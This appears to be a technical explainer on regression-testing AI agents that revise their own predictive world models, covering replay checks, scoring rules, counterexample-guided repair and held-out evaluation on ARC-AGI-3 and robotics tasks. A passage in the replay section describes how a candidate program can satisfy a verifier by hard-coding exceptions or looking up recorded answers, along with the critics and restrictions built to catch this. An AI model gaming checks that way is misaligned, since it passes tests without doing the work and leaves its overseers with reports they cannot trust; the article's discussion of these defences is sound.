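# Regression testing for agents that rewrite their own predictive models

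## Agents that revise their own world models, and the test an update must pass

Some AI agents keep an internal model that predicts what will happen next, and rewrite it when a prediction fails. Regression testing such an agent means checking the proposed new model against past observations before the agent relies on it. The name comes from software engineering, where programmers rerun old tests after changing a program. Much of the practice carries over, but programmers test against a written account of how the system should behave, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment usually lacks.

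Researchers call the predictive part of the agent its world model. Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *World Models*, trace the idea to an early design by Jürgen Schmidhuber, in which a controller had an extra module that learned to predict future inputs from earlier inputs and actions. Ha and Schmidhuber later showed that an agent could train entirely inside the simulations such a module generates. In the usual notation $o_t$ is the observation at step $t$, $a_t$ the action, and $h_t$ the whole history of observations and actions up to that point. The world model supplies

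$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t),$$

the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and a proposed action. The model needs the history because the latest observation may show very little. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the example of deleting a file, which changes the state of a computer and may produce no informative output at all.

### Three forms of world model

A world model can be a neural network. Dreamer 4, the agent in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), has a tokenizer that compresses video frames into numerical representations and a dynamics model that predicts those representations from the actions. The agent practises its task inside these predictions. The network stores what it has learned in numerical weights, and many predictions depend on the same weights. Updating the network means training it further, which changes these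 shared weights and can cause catastrophic forgetting, a large loss of earlier abilities.

Other agents write their world model as a program. In *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes code that turns each observation into objects and relations, then applies rules for what each action does to them. An update is an edit to this code, which a person can read. *MEMENTO 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also keeps a rulebook in ordinary language, and the language model writes the code from it.

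A language model can also make the predictions itself. Given a description of the environment, the history and the proposed action, it writes the next observation as text. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents a model trained to do this. *How To Train Your World Model* (2026) compares adapting such a model by fine-tuning, which changes its weights, with adapting it by retrieval, which adds relevant stored material to the prompt and leaves the weights unchanged.

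### The update loop

An agent's current world model is called the incumbent, and the agent consults it before acting. The agents in *How To Train Your World Model* list several possible actions, predict the observation each would produce, have a language model rate each predicted observation from 1 to 10, and take the action with the highest rating. The environment then returns a real observation, which goes into the record, the stored history of observations and actions. If the real observation contradicts the prediction, the agent may propose a replacement model, called the candidate. The agent tests the candidate, and a rule called the acceptance gate determines whether it replaces the incumbent.

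MEMENTO 3 runs this loop after each action. A failed prediction can come from a wrong rule or from code that implements a correct rule badly, so its language model chooses whether to keep the present model, revise the rulebook, or repair the code and leave the rulebook unchanged. The gate then imposes two conditions. The language model must judge the code faithful to the rulebook, and the code must pass a replay test, a mechanical check that it reproduces every recorded observation when run over the recorded actions. A candidate that fails either condition goes back for another revision.

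The loop works only if the agent notices its errors in time. Schema compares prediction with observation at every step and discards the rest of the plan at the first mismatch. Zeng and colleagues switched this check off on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small grid games whose rules the player must discover. In one game, the agent assumed that refuelling stations were reusable and committed to a 43-action plan that depended on returning to one. The station vanished after the first action, although the model had predicted it would remain. The agent carried out the other 42 actions and ran out of energy.

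An update can also reduce everyday prediction errors without improving the model, because the agent uses that model to choose its actions. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) observes that when an agent updates its model and behaviour together, an apparent gain in the model may come from the agent learning to avoid situations the model handles badly. Running the incumbent and candidate models over the same recorded actions rules out this explanation.

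### A repair that breaks an old prediction

AR25, another ARC-AGI-3 game, shows why the candidate needs testing on more than the error that prompted it. The player moves shapes and mirror axes until the shapes and their reflections cover a set of targets. An arrow key moves the selected object, so a program that predicts the next screen must first use a marker on the screen to identify which object is selected.

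On the third level, a target obscured the marker on one piece. The agent rewrote the part of its program that identifies the selected object, and predictions on that level improved. But the program used the same code for the first level, which the agent had already completed. Of sixteen recorded transitions from the first level, the old program had predicted all correctly and the new one predicted only one. Agreement with the whole history available at each point fell from 42 of 43 transitions to 30 of 46.

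Zeng and colleagues had removed the replay tool from this run to measure its contribution, so nothing alerted the agent to the damage. Anyone judging the update by its results on the level the agent was playing would have approved it.

### Regression testing in software, and what changes for a learned model

Programmers face the same problem when a bug fix breaks a feature that used to work. *Lessons learned from replicating a study on information-retrieval based test case prioritization* (Minhas, Irshad and colleagues, 2022) quotes the standard vocabulary of systems and software engineering, which defines regression testing as selective retesting to verify that modifications have had no unintended effects and that the system "still complies with its specified requirements". The ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1 definition, reproduced in imbus' *regression testing*, also covers changes to the environment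 in which the software runs, since these can break a program even when its code has not changed.

Each test pairs an input with an expected output. According to *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026), generators such as EvoSuite and Randoop take the expected output from what the code currently does. This assumes that the code is correct, and a test with a wrong expectation will pass faulty code. An agent would make the same mistake if it used the incumbent model's old predictions as the expected outputs, because a candidate would score lower for every error it corrected. The recorded outcomes from the environment are a better source of expected outputs.

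Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, points out that the agent has no complete specification of an ARC-AGI-3 game, so a test can check a model only against a finite history. A mismatch is concrete evidence for revising the model, but a match does not show how the model will do in situations the agent has not met. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a box that stops when it reaches a wall. If every wall so far has been in column 7, "a box stops at a wall" and "a box stops at column 7" fit the record equally well, but they give different predictions once a wall appears in another column.

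Probabilistic outputs also complicate regression testing. In *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023) argue from a case study on detecting toxic text that regression testing for language models needs different notions of correctness and must handle outputs that vary between runs. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) make a similar argument about whole agents in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, calling their correctness "distributional rather than point-valued". One query may have several acceptable answers, and a test may pass on one run and fail on the next although nothing has changed. *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore defines a regression as a statistically significant drop in quality. This means one wrong prediction by a world model is weak evidence of a regression unless the model and the environment are both deterministic.

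The expected answers may also have gone out of date. This happens to software tests too, but engineers can usually find out which tests are affected. *A Safe Regression Testing Technique for Web Services based on WSDL Specification* (2015) compares the old and new specifications of a web service and labels as obsolete any test that the new version makes invalid. An agent seldom receives a new specification when the system it models changes. *AgentAssay* describes a scenario in which a customer-support agent routes 93 per cent of tickets correctly on Monday but only 71 per cent by Wednesday, because a provider has updated the agent's language model without notice. If a second agent had a world model of that routing system, its observations from Monday would still be an accurate record of the old system, but that system would no longer exist.

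### Scoring a prediction that carries probabilities

When a model gives probabilities, the test needs a way to grade them. The logarithmic score is

$$S(p, y) = -\log p(y),$$

where $y$ is the observation that occurred and $p(y)$ the probability the model gave it. Lower is better here, although, as Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, note, part of the literature reverses the sign. To compare two models, one averages their scores over the same observations. Suppose an agent pulled a lever twice, and the door opened once and stayed shut once. The incumbent gave each outcome a probability of 0.5 both times; the candidate gave "opens" 0.9 both times. With logarithms to base 2, which give the score in bits:

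- Incumbent: (−log₂ 0.5 − log₂ 0.5) / 2 = (1.00 + 1.00) / 2 = 1.00 bit
- Candidate: (−log₂ 0.9 − log₂ 0.1) / 2 = (0.15 + 3.32) / 2 = 1.74 bits

The candidate's confidence gained it 0.85 of a bit when it was right and cost it 2.32 when it was wrong.

The score is strictly proper: a model achieves the lowest expected score only by giving the true probabilities. Other scores share this property, but Waghmare and Ziegel warn that strictly proper scores can rank two imperfect models differently even with unlimited data, so the choice of score may decide which model passes. Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, recommends always including the logarithmic score because it is the only strictly proper score that is local, meaning that it depends only on the probability given to what actually happened.

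A program that predicts one outcome with certainty scores zero when it is right and infinity when it is wrong. The exact replay test in MEMENTO 3 is this extreme case, since one mismatch disqualifies the candidate. Language models that return text without usable probabilities need another measure. *How To Train Your World Model* uses several kinds of string similarity. These are convenient, but they can score a wrong prediction highly, because sentences with opposite meanings, such as "the door is open" and "the door is shut", can share most of their characters.

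Whatever scoring rule is used, a model tends to look better than it really is on the data used to build it. Suppose a door opens on half of all pulls, but happened to open on both of the two pulls recorded. The model that best fits this record gives "opens" a probability of 1 and scores 0 bits per pull, which is better than the true model's 1 bit. But its score becomes infinite the first time the door stays shut. This kind of error is general because training looks for the parameters with the lowest average score on the available data, including any accidental patterns. An agent that edits a program until it matches an observation has also fitted the program to that observation, even though no weights have changed. This is why a candidate is scored on held-out observations, which were not used to build or repair it.

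Memorisation alone can produce many correct predictions. *Right Screen, Wrong Transition* (2026) tests a world model for graphical interfaces that learned from 1.85 million transitions. The model's prediction placed the correct next screen first 68.3 per cent of the time, compared with 44.6 per cent for a baseline that relied on memorisation. The difference is decent evidence that the model generalises, but without the baseline a reader might have credited the model's entire score to understanding.

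### Four explanations for a failed check

Suppose that, in the record, the agent pulled a lever and the door opened, but a candidate model predicts that the door stays shut. We cannot tell what went wrong from the mismatch alone.

The candidate may be wrong, as it was in AR25. The agent should then reject it or send it back for repair with the failed observation attached as a counterexample. MEMENTO 3's distinction between a bad rule and bad code helps here, because the two faults need repairs in different places.

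Or the world may have changed since the agent made the observation. If somebody has disconnected the lever, the candidate is right about how the door works now, and forcing it to reproduce the old result would build a false rule into it. Statisticians call this distribution shift, meaning that the conditions in which a model will be used differ from those in which its data were collected. The agent should pull the lever again if it safely can, and then either stop using the old observation or limit it to the period in which it held.

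Noise is another possible cause, since the door may stick now and then or a sensor may have misread it. Huo and colleagues note that developers may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a defect, a sampling artefact, an environmental condition, or some interaction among them. The remedy is to average scores over many comparable cases and not to change a rule because of a single one. A candidate that reproduces every chance event in the record has probably memorised the record, and Rodionov cautions that exact matching may draw an agent's effort towards incidental visual details.

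A candidate model may describe the world in different terms from the model it would replace. If it tracks a door's latch instead of the door, it may contain the right mechanism and still fail the test because its readout, the function that turns its internal state into a predicted observation, does not produce "door open" in the expected form. It makes sense to correct the readout and compare again before judging the model. Choosing what to compare also requires care. The verifier in *OPINE-World* (2026) checks only selected fields of the objects that the agent's own program extracts from each observation, so revising the extraction step can change the expected answer as well as the prediction.

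Some settings rule out some of these explanations in advance. Zhao and colleagues model each ARC-AGI-3 game as deterministic, with rules that stay fixed while the agent learns them. Under those assumptions, neither noise nor a changed world can explain a mismatch, so it is reasonable to require a perfect replay. An agent that works with web services, machines or people cannot make these assumptions. It might attribute a faulty candidate's errors to a change in the world, discard good evidence and adopt a bad model. It might also reject a correct update because it conflicts with observations made before the world changed, and keep acting on rules that no longer hold.

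## Replaying past interactions through the new model

In a deterministic game, the same actions from the same starting point always produce the same frames, so MEMENTO 3 plans only with a model that reproduces the whole record.

### One replay from start to finish

A candidate in MEMENTO 3 is a Python program. An initialiser builds an internal state from the first frame, a transition function updates that state after each action, and a renderer draws the state as a frame. Given a recorded attempt at a level, Zhao and colleagues test the program as follows:

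1. The initialiser reads the first recorded frame, $o_0$, and builds the internal state $\hat s_0$.
2. The transition function takes $\hat s_0$ and the first recorded action, $a_0$, and returns a new state, $\hat s_1$.
3. The renderer draws $\hat s_1$ as a predicted frame, $\hat o_1$, a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells.
4. The verifier compares all 4,096 cells with the recorded frame, $o_1$.
5. The transition function continues from $\hat s_1$ with the next recorded action, and so on to the end of the attempt.

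Writing $\iota$ for the initialiser, $f$ for the transition function and $\rho$ for the renderer, the replay computes

$$\hat s_0=\iota(o_0),\qquad \hat s_{t+1}=f(\hat s_t,a_t),\qquad \hat o_{t+1}=\rho(\hat s_{t+1}).$$

For an attempt with $T$ actions, the program passes if

$$\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\mathbf 1[\hat o_{t+1}=o_{t+1}]=1.$$

Each term is 1 if the two frames match in every cell and 0 otherwise, so a single wrong cell makes the whole product 0. Each reset and each new level starts another attempt with its own first frame, and the program must pass on every attempt. The replay uses none of the agent's moves, because the benchmark counts only actions sent to the game.

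After the first frame, the program receives only actions, so it must keep track of anything that later frames depend on, including things the screen does not show. *Tycho* (Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati, 2026) describes another agent for ARC-AGI-3 and illustrates the problem with a level that scrolls. The same picture can appear at two places in the level, and moving right from each leads to a different frame. A program that tracks its position can predict both frames, but one that works out its state afresh from each picture will get at least one wrong.

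The replay also gives the planner a starting state. When a candidate model passes, the replay has brought its internal state, including hidden quantities, up to the present point in the game, and the planner searches forward from there.

### How a mismatch shapes the next candidate

A failed replay shows which recorded action the program mispredicted, what it predicted and what the game returned. *OPINE-World* uses this in a method called counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. A language model writes a program, and the verifier runs it over the record. The language model then receives any transitions the program got wrong, along with the old program and the agent's written hypotheses. It writes a new program that must account for the counterexamples and everything else in the record.

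That last requirement guards against the kind of damage seen in AR25. If the verifier checked only the latest counterexample, an agent could alternate forever between a rule that fits the first level and one that fits the third. Checking both levels each time forces the agent to find a program that fits both.

Small differences make good counterexamples because they narrow the search for the fault. Suppose a program predicts that the player stays put, but in the recorded frame the player has moved one cell to the right. Only the horizontal position differs, so the language model can start with the rule that updates it. The rule's condition may be wrong, for example because it assumes a wall that isn't there, or the rule may move the player the wrong distance.

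A prediction can also be right for the wrong reason. In one game that Lehmann and colleagues describe, the program predicted that the player could safely step into the cell of a moving patrol because the patrol would have moved on. The step was safe only because contact made the patrol explode and disappear. The program would have passed a test that checked only whether the player survived, but the error was visible in the frame, and the language model added a rule for removing patrols. The new program then reproduced all 168 transitions in the test and found a 12-action route, which the agent followed to the goal.

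Several errors may share one cause, so rewriting the program after each one can be wasteful. After a failed prediction, OPINE-World can postpone the rewrite for up to five moves, three errors or three completed plans. The language model then receives the related counterexamples together.

The loop has a weakness, because the quickest way to satisfy the verifier may be to add an exception for the transition that failed. In OPINE-World, a separate critic reads programs that have passed and looks for numbers tied to one layout or for interactions the code leaves out. Rodionov's agent regularly prompts the language model to replace special cases with shared rules, and its verifier prints a warning whenever the program patches a visual detail that the program's rules do not explain. In the extreme case, a program could look up the answers in the record, so OPINE-World refuses to load code that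 refers to the record's file.

### Checking single steps and checking whole runs

MEMENTO 3 carries one internal state through a whole attempt, which makes its replay multi-step. OPINE-World's verifier checks one step at a time. For each recorded transition it extracts a state $x_t$ from the real observation, along with any history the program needs, and applies the recorded action. It then compares the result with the state extracted from the next real observation:

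$$V\big(f(x_t,a_t)\big)=V(x_{t+1})\quad\text{and}\quad \hat r_t=r_t\quad\text{for every } t.$$

Here $V$ selects the fields to compare, $r_t$ is the recorded reward, and $\hat r_t$ is the predicted reward. In these games, the reward marks the completion of a level.

The two designs should accept the same programs if each frame shows everything that affects the future and the test requires perfect matches. A program that predicts the second frame perfectly from the first is then in the right state to predict the third, and so on through the attempt.

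A one-step test resets the model to the real observations before each prediction, so small errors don't accumulate. A planner gets no such correction when it simulates 40 actions from one starting state. If a model predicts 99 per cent of transitions correctly and its errors are independent, it will get through a 40-step run without an error only about 67 per cent of the time ($0.99^{40}\approx 0.67$).

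One-step checks are more useful than multi-step replays for finding faults, because after the first wrong frame in a replay, later mismatches may just be consequences of the same mistake. For deciding whether to rely on the model, it makes sense to use replays as long as the agent's plans.

### Which parts of a frame must match

Some details on a screen can't be predicted from the available evidence. Lehmann and colleagues describe a bar, 64 cells long, that shrinks as the player uses up a hidden budget of moves. After one action the bar has 63 cells. Any budget from 43 to 127 moves would produce that, so after the second action the bar could have 61, 62 or 63 cells. An exact test makes the program choose one budget. A choice that fits so far may still prove wrong within the next few moves, even though every rule that matters for play is correct.

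Tycho lets the program leave such cells blank or offer up to five alternative versions of the frame. The verifier accepts a prediction if every cell the program filled in matches the record, either in the main version or in one of the alternatives. A program could therefore pass by predicting a single background cell in each frame and leaving the other 4,095 blank, so the verifier also reports coverage, the share of cells the program filled in. That program would have a coverage of 0.02 per cent, whereas the programs in the main Tycho experiments averaged more than 99 per cent.

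OPINE-World handles the same kind of display with a mask. The program can mask a timer so that the verifier ignores it, but the verifier accepts the mask only if it is a continuous strip no more than two cells wide. This limit prevents the program from masking a whole region that it predicts badly.

Tycho's verifier also leaves out transitions in which nothing changed on the screen and the program predicted no change. Otherwise a program whose only rule was "nothing happens" would score well in any game where most actions have no effect. The verifier separately checks whether the program recognises a completed level or a lost game, because a model can predict all the movement correctly and still have the wrong rule for winning.

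The verifiers also differ in how much of the record they use and in what happens after a failure. MEMENTO 3 replays every attempt and withholds a failing program from the planner. Tycho replays only the latest attempt at each level, and the agent may keep acting whatever the result. Rodionov's verifier covers every attempt. He prompts the language model to run it after each change to the program, but nothing enforces this.

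### Replay when the observations are noisy

When sensors are noisy, even the true model would fail an exact replay, so *EMPIRIC* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pass-or-fail test with a measure of how closely the model fits the data. The robot starts with a physics engine that simulates how rigid objects move and collide. A language model adds code for mechanisms the engine lacks, such as glue, wind or heating. This code has unknown parameters, such as the force of a particular fan. The robot replays the recorded actions through the model with different parameter values and gives more weight to values that predict the measurements more closely.

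If the sensor errors are independent, the standard rule for doing this is Bayes' theorem:

$$p(\theta\mid D)\;\propto\; p(\theta)\prod_t p\big(o_{t+1}\mid \hat o^{\,\theta}_{t+1}\big),$$

where $D$ is the record, $\theta$ a setting of the parameters, $p(\theta)$ its probability before the test and $\hat o^{\,\theta}_{t+1}$ the observation it predicts. Suppose a sensor reports that a ball rolled 10 cm, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 cm. A fan force that predicts 10.5 cm fits this measurement about 79 times better than one that predicts 13 cm. An exact test would have rejected both.

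The agent changes the code itself when no setting of the parameters explains what happened. For example, two glued blocks may come apart in one lift and hold together in another, although they look the same both times. No single value for the glue's strength explains both results. The agent can add a hidden variable that tracks how long the blocks have been touching, and a rule that the glue holds once that time passes a threshold.

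The agent can use this procedure to tell noise from a faulty model because it knows how large the sensor errors are. Liang and colleagues supply these noise levels in their simulated tasks. An agent that had to estimate them could mistake a missing mechanism for a bad sensor, or invent a mechanism to explain a reading that was off by chance.

EMPIRIC solved all 25 of its simulated runs, five in each of five domains. It solved 20 without the built-in parameter fitting and 21 without explicit treatment of uncertainty. With samples this small, if removing the component made no difference, a split at least as uneven would arise by chance about 5 per cent of the time in the first comparison and 11 per cent in the second, by Fisher's exact test. The agents sometimes wrote their own fitting code when they lacked the built-in version, which may have narrowed the gap. The most failures came in a task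 where the robot releases balloons to lift a box. A balloon that hits the ceiling bursts, and the robot cannot undo a release. The full system solved all five runs of this task, while the version without fitting solved two and the version without explicit uncertainty solved three.

Zhao and colleagues also had to give up exact matching when they tried MEMENTO 3 on the Atari game Pong, because replayed frames still had small errors in the drawing and in the movement of the paddles. The mismatches still guided repairs. For example, the first rule for how the ball bounces off a paddle did not allow horizontal returns, so the language model rewrote it after a hit near the centre produced one. But the researchers used play rather than replay to judge when the predictive model was good enough, and stopped learning once a controller using it won 21–0. The same controller then won 21–0 in three more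 games with different openings. These wins are strong evidence that the predictive model is accurate enough for this controller against this opponent, but they don't show how well it predicts positions that the controller avoids.

### What the game results can show

ARC-AGI-3 scores an agent by comparing its number of actions on each level with the number people needed when they first played it. An agent that takes twice as many actions as people gets a quarter of the credit for the level. Later levels count for more, and the maximum score is 100. MEMENTO 3, using the language model Claude Opus 5, scored 100. It completed all 25 public games in 7,518 actions, while the human baseline was 17,135. OPINE-World, using the earlier Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20 of the games and scored 78.4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 without OPINE-World scored 1.5 per cent.

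These runs do not isolate the effect of the replay test, because both systems also add planners, notes and other tools. Lehmann and colleagues tested a version of Tycho that kept no world-model program, so it had nothing to replay. With Opus 4.8 it scored 79.07, about the same as OPINE-World, but at a higher reasoning setting. Tycho with Opus 5 completed all 25 games in 6,641 actions, fewer than MEMENTO 3 took with the same language model, without having to pass an exact replay before acting. Zhao and colleagues tested their agent with and without its rulebook, but kept the replay test in both versions. The agent used 617 actions over three games with the rulebook and 677 without it.

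The AR25 run that Zeng and colleagues carried out without a replay tool is closer to what we need. It shows the kind of damage that replay can catch, but a single run cannot show how often such damage occurs or how much it costs. Rodionov's comparison covers all 25 games, with two language models and two levels of reasoning effort. The agents with verification scored higher than the agents without it in all four settings:

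| Language model and effort | Without verification | With verification |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73.09 | 74.78 |

The agents with verification consistently did better, but they also received a fixed program structure, templates and tools for diagnosing errors. Rodionov warns that replay alone may not explain the gain. Each agent played each game once, and verification raised the computing cost by 16 to 49 per cent. None of these comparisons removes only the replay test across many games. That would require running the same agent with and without the test, several times per game, changing nothing else.

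Lehmann and colleagues asked whether a model that replays the record more accurately leads to better play. They compared four ways of maintaining the model, all with Opus 4.8. In two of them, a separate language-model agent called the builder writes and repairs the program.

| Who maintains the model | Score | Levels completed (of 183) | Transitions predicted correctly | Calls to the builder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
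| Nobody (no model) | 79.07 | 157 | – | – |
| The playing agent | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | 0 |
| The builder, when the playing agent asks | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | 147 |
| The builder, automatically after a failed check | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | 1,192 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate models but scored lower than repair on request. This does not show that automatic repair makes play worse, because each policy had only one run and a different selection of games could have reversed the order. The accuracy figures also cover only the actions for which a working program was available, which was 52 per cent of them under automatic repair. Automatic repair plausibly scored lower because the repairs used up language-model calls, since five of the seven games it failed to finish hit the limit on those calls. The comparison does show that an agent can play well with a model that fails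 most of its replay checks, provided it does not depend on the model for every decision.

### Different rules that fit the same record

Replay cannot choose between the wall rule and the column-7 rule for boxes while every recorded wall is in column 7. Zhao and colleagues express this in terms of probability. Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two programs that reproduce the whole record $D$. Each gives the recorded observations a probability of 1, so Bayes' theorem leaves their relative odds where they began:

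$$\frac{p(\theta\mid D)}{p(\theta'\mid D)}=\frac{p(\theta)}{p(\theta')}.$$

Suppose we thought the wall rule was four times as likely as the column rule before looking at the record. It is still four times as likely after ten pushes against walls in column 7, or a thousand, because both rules predict the same results there. One push towards a wall in column 12 would show which rule is right. A long record is therefore weak evidence if it keeps repeating the same situation. This is also true when outcomes are noisy, because two models keep their original odds if they assign the same probabilities to everything in the record.

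Choosing between the surviving models requires another criterion, and MEMENTO 3 uses simplicity. In the idealised version of its rule, each extra bit in a model's description halves the model's prior probability, so a model that takes three more bits to describe starts out one-eighth as likely. In practice, a language model judges which version is simpler, and the verifier tests each simplified version again. Simplicity is a reasonable criterion, but it adds no evidence about the game. In Rodionov's experiments, prompts to simplify the program raised the score by 3.39 to 8.38 points in three settings and lowered it by 2.94 points in the weakest setting. He suggests that repeated rewriting can damage a model that is only partly formed.

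The record may also contain nothing about the goal. In one Tycho run, the builder repeatedly reported that its program reproduced every observed transition of a game about moving coloured blocks. The agent had never completed a level, so it had no example of success. It guessed several goals from pictures on the screen, found plans that reached them in the model, and carried out the plans. The model's accurate mechanics made it easy to pursue these goals efficiently, but the goals were wrong, and the agent had still not completed a level after 314 actions.

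### Errors the agent never meets

More experience does not always expose a wrong model, because the model influences which experiences the agent has. Suppose a model wrongly treats a red tile as a wall. The agent always plans a route around the tile, and the model's predictions along that route are correct. The record grows but never includes an attempt to step on the tile, so the replay test keeps passing and the error goes undetected.

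Zhao and colleagues give a condition for this. Let $\pi$ be the rule by which the agent picks actions from its model's plans. Let $R$ be the set of histories the agent can reach by following $\pi$, and let $E$ be the set of histories in which the model mispredicts the result of the action that $\pi$ would choose next. The model can go uncorrected as long as

$$E\cap R=\varnothing,$$

which means that the agent never arrives at a situation where its own choice would reveal an error. The model may still be wrong about any number of actions that the agent does not take.

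Such an error is harmless if the detour is short, but serious if the only way to the goal crosses the red tile. In one case of what Rodionov calls tunnel vision, an agent with the verification tools spent 1,008 actions on a level that takes people 61. He left that batch of runs out of his results because a restart of the host computer interrupted it. An agent in this position can pass every replay test and still make no progress.

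One remedy is to keep several models that all fit the record. Zhao and colleagues extended MEMENTO 3 to maintain more than one rulebook and program. The agent picks one model at random for each stretch of planning and tests all of them against what happens. Models that produce the same plan count as one in the draw, so near-duplicates do not reduce a different model's chance of being picked. If one model treats the red tile as a wall and another does not, the agent will eventually try to walk onto it.

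On the one game where they tried this, the agent needed 597 actions with two models in parallel, compared with 899 with a single model. It used fewer actions on eight of the nine levels. But they ran each version only once, and the number of actions can vary a lot between runs. Rodionov's agent, which keeps one predictive model and used a different language model, finished the same game in 645 actions. The second model may save far fewer than 302 actions.

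### Choosing actions that expose errors

An agent can also look for gaps in its evidence and act to fill them. OPINE-World records what happened each time it applied an action to a type of object in a given context. Suppose it has told the player to move right ten times, and the player moved six times and stayed put four times. For each effect $e$, OPINE-World estimates a probability

$$\hat q(e)=\frac{1+C(e)}{m+n},$$

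where $C(e)$ is the number of times the effect occurred, $n$ the total number of trials and $m$ the number of possible effects. With two possible effects this gives 7/12 for moving and 5/12 for staying. OPINE-World then measures the uncertainty by the entropy of these probabilities, scaled to run from 0 for a certain outcome to 1 for an even split. Here it is 0.98.

In a deterministic game, mixed results mean that the model is missing a distinction. For example, the player might move all six times the way is clear and stay put all four times a wall blocks it. Splitting the cases by whether there is a wall lowers the uncertainty to 0.54 for the clear cases and 0.65 for the blocked ones, and further consistent trials would reduce it towards zero. OPINE-World shows the agent which combinations of object and action have few or conflicting results, so that it can try those next. This reasoning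 is less reliable in a noisy world, where mixed results might be due to chance rather than a missing distinction.

Removing this uncertainty tracking lowered OPINE-World's average score over the 25 games from 78.40 to 58.16, and the number of completed games from 20 to 12. In several of the failures, the agent repeated familiar sequences without testing an interaction it needed. After 400 actions per game, the full system had scored 65.97 and the version without tracking 52.96. A version that explored by sometimes heading for a random object had scored only 39.49. *OPINE-World* also reports that the tracking helps the language model write programs that generalise better, even when every version receives the same observations, so the drop in score is not due to exploration alone.

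EMPIRIC chooses experiments by how much they should reveal about the unknown parameters. It draws $K$ plausible settings and computes, for each setting $i$, the probability $r_i$ that a certain outcome will occur, such as two blocks staying attached. The expected information from the experiment is

$$\mathbb H\Big(\tfrac1K\sum_i r_i\Big)-\tfrac1K\sum_i \mathbb H(r_i),$$

where $\mathbb H$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome. Take two settings. If one says the blocks will certainly hold and the other says they will certainly separate, the experiment is worth 1 bit, because the result will show which is right. If both give a probability of one half, the experiment is worth nothing. The outcome is just as hard to predict in the second case, but the difficulty comes from chance, and seeing the result would not help the agent choose between the settings.

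Liang and colleagues also tried the method in a single recorded run on a physical robot with a fan and two dominoes of unknown weight. The robot first blew air at the green domino, where predictions from the plausible settings differed most, and then at the grey one. Only the grey domino moved. The robot learned from these two gusts that the fan could not blow the green domino to its target, so it stood the grey domino upwind to knock the green one there. It predicted a slide of 10.1 ± 2.3 cm, and the domino slid 9.9 cm.

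Sometimes an agent can test its model without taking extra actions. In a game that Lehmann and colleagues describe, pistons push pieces past obstacles, and the agent's model assumed that every piston extends downwards. A search of all 6,888 states reachable in the model found no way to finish the level. If the level has a solution, that result is evidence against the model, and a replay test could not have provided it. The agent then found a plan under a different rule, that a piston extends away from the surface holding it. When it took the plan's first action, the pistons extended in the predicted directions. The agent noted that it had not yet seen a piston carry a piece upwards, and the twelfth action confirmed that one could. It finished the level in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

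## Holding observations back and choosing what to score

A program can pass a replay test without containing any rules if its code lists every recorded situation and action with the observation that followed. Such a program would fail in the first situation that is not in the record. OPINE-World forbids programs from reading the record's file, but this does not prevent a program from including the list in its own code.

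### What held-out observations expose

In *PatchWorld*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model can predict by lookup alone. In their system, also called PatchWorld, a language model writes a world model in Python from recorded episodes. They used seven text environments, including household chores, a web shop, a maze and Wordle. For comparison, they built a predictor with no rules. It looked up the exact observation and action in the training data and returned the observation that most often followed, or nothing if there was no match. They graded predictions by token F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of true words that the prediction includes.

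When the predictor found a match, it scored almost perfectly, averaging at least 0.94 in each of the six environments that had any matches. But on average only 33 per cent of held-out transitions had a match, and the predictor's overall score was 0.32. Replaying the training episodes could not have revealed this weakness, because every transition in them has a match.

Holding data back exposes memorisation only if the held-out data differ from the training data. The maze environment had 26 mazes, and 87 per cent of its held-out transitions matched a training transition exactly. The lookup predictor scored 0.87 there, while the rules PatchWorld wrote scored 0.80. In the web shop, no held-out transition matched, so the lookup predictor scored zero. It is therefore worth running a lookup predictor on any held-out set before using that set to judge a candidate.

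### Where to cut the record

The simplest split assigns each transition to training or testing at random, but consecutive steps are too similar for this to work. If an agent opens a drawer and finds a key, the next observation still shows the open drawer and the key. When the first step is held out and the next is in the training data, the language model that writes the candidate has already seen what the held-out step revealed. With 60 per cent of transitions in training, a held-out step from the middle of an episode has at least one neighbour in the training data 84 per cent of the time ($1-0.4^2=0.84$).

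Holding out whole episodes removes this leak but leaves another between episodes from the same instance of an environment, such as one particular maze. PatchWorld's data contain three episodes for each instance. If episodes were assigned to training or testing at random, the same arithmetic gives an 84 per cent chance that a held-out episode shares its maze with a training episode, in which case a candidate could predict the walls by remembering them. Bai and colleagues therefore split by instance, which keeps all attempts at one maze on the same side of the split. The same problem arises in predicting which students will stop using an online course, and *A Time-Synchronous Prequential Evaluation Framework for Next-Week Student Disengagement Prediction* (2026) notes that partitioning the data by student can reduce leakage.

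The right unit to hold out depends on where the agent will use the model. An agent that will keep working in one building should hold out episodes, because it needs to remember where that building's doors are, and a test on other buildings would penalise it for that knowledge. An agent that will work in new buildings should hold out whole buildings. An agent playing a single ARC-AGI-3 game has only one instance, so it must hold out attempts or levels. Later levels may introduce new rules, so failure on a held-out level is weak evidence of memorisation.

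A third option is to train on earlier observations and test on later ones, which matches the task the agent faces. *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (2019) describes leaving a gap of unused data between the two sets to make them more independent.

Combining these splits, by holding back a few early episodes as well as all the recent ones, helps to explain a failure. If the candidate predicts the early held-out episodes well but the recent ones badly, memorisation is an unlikely cause, because it would have hurt both. More likely, the world has changed or the agent has reached an unfamiliar part of it. If the candidate predicts both sets badly, we should suspect a fault in the candidate itself.

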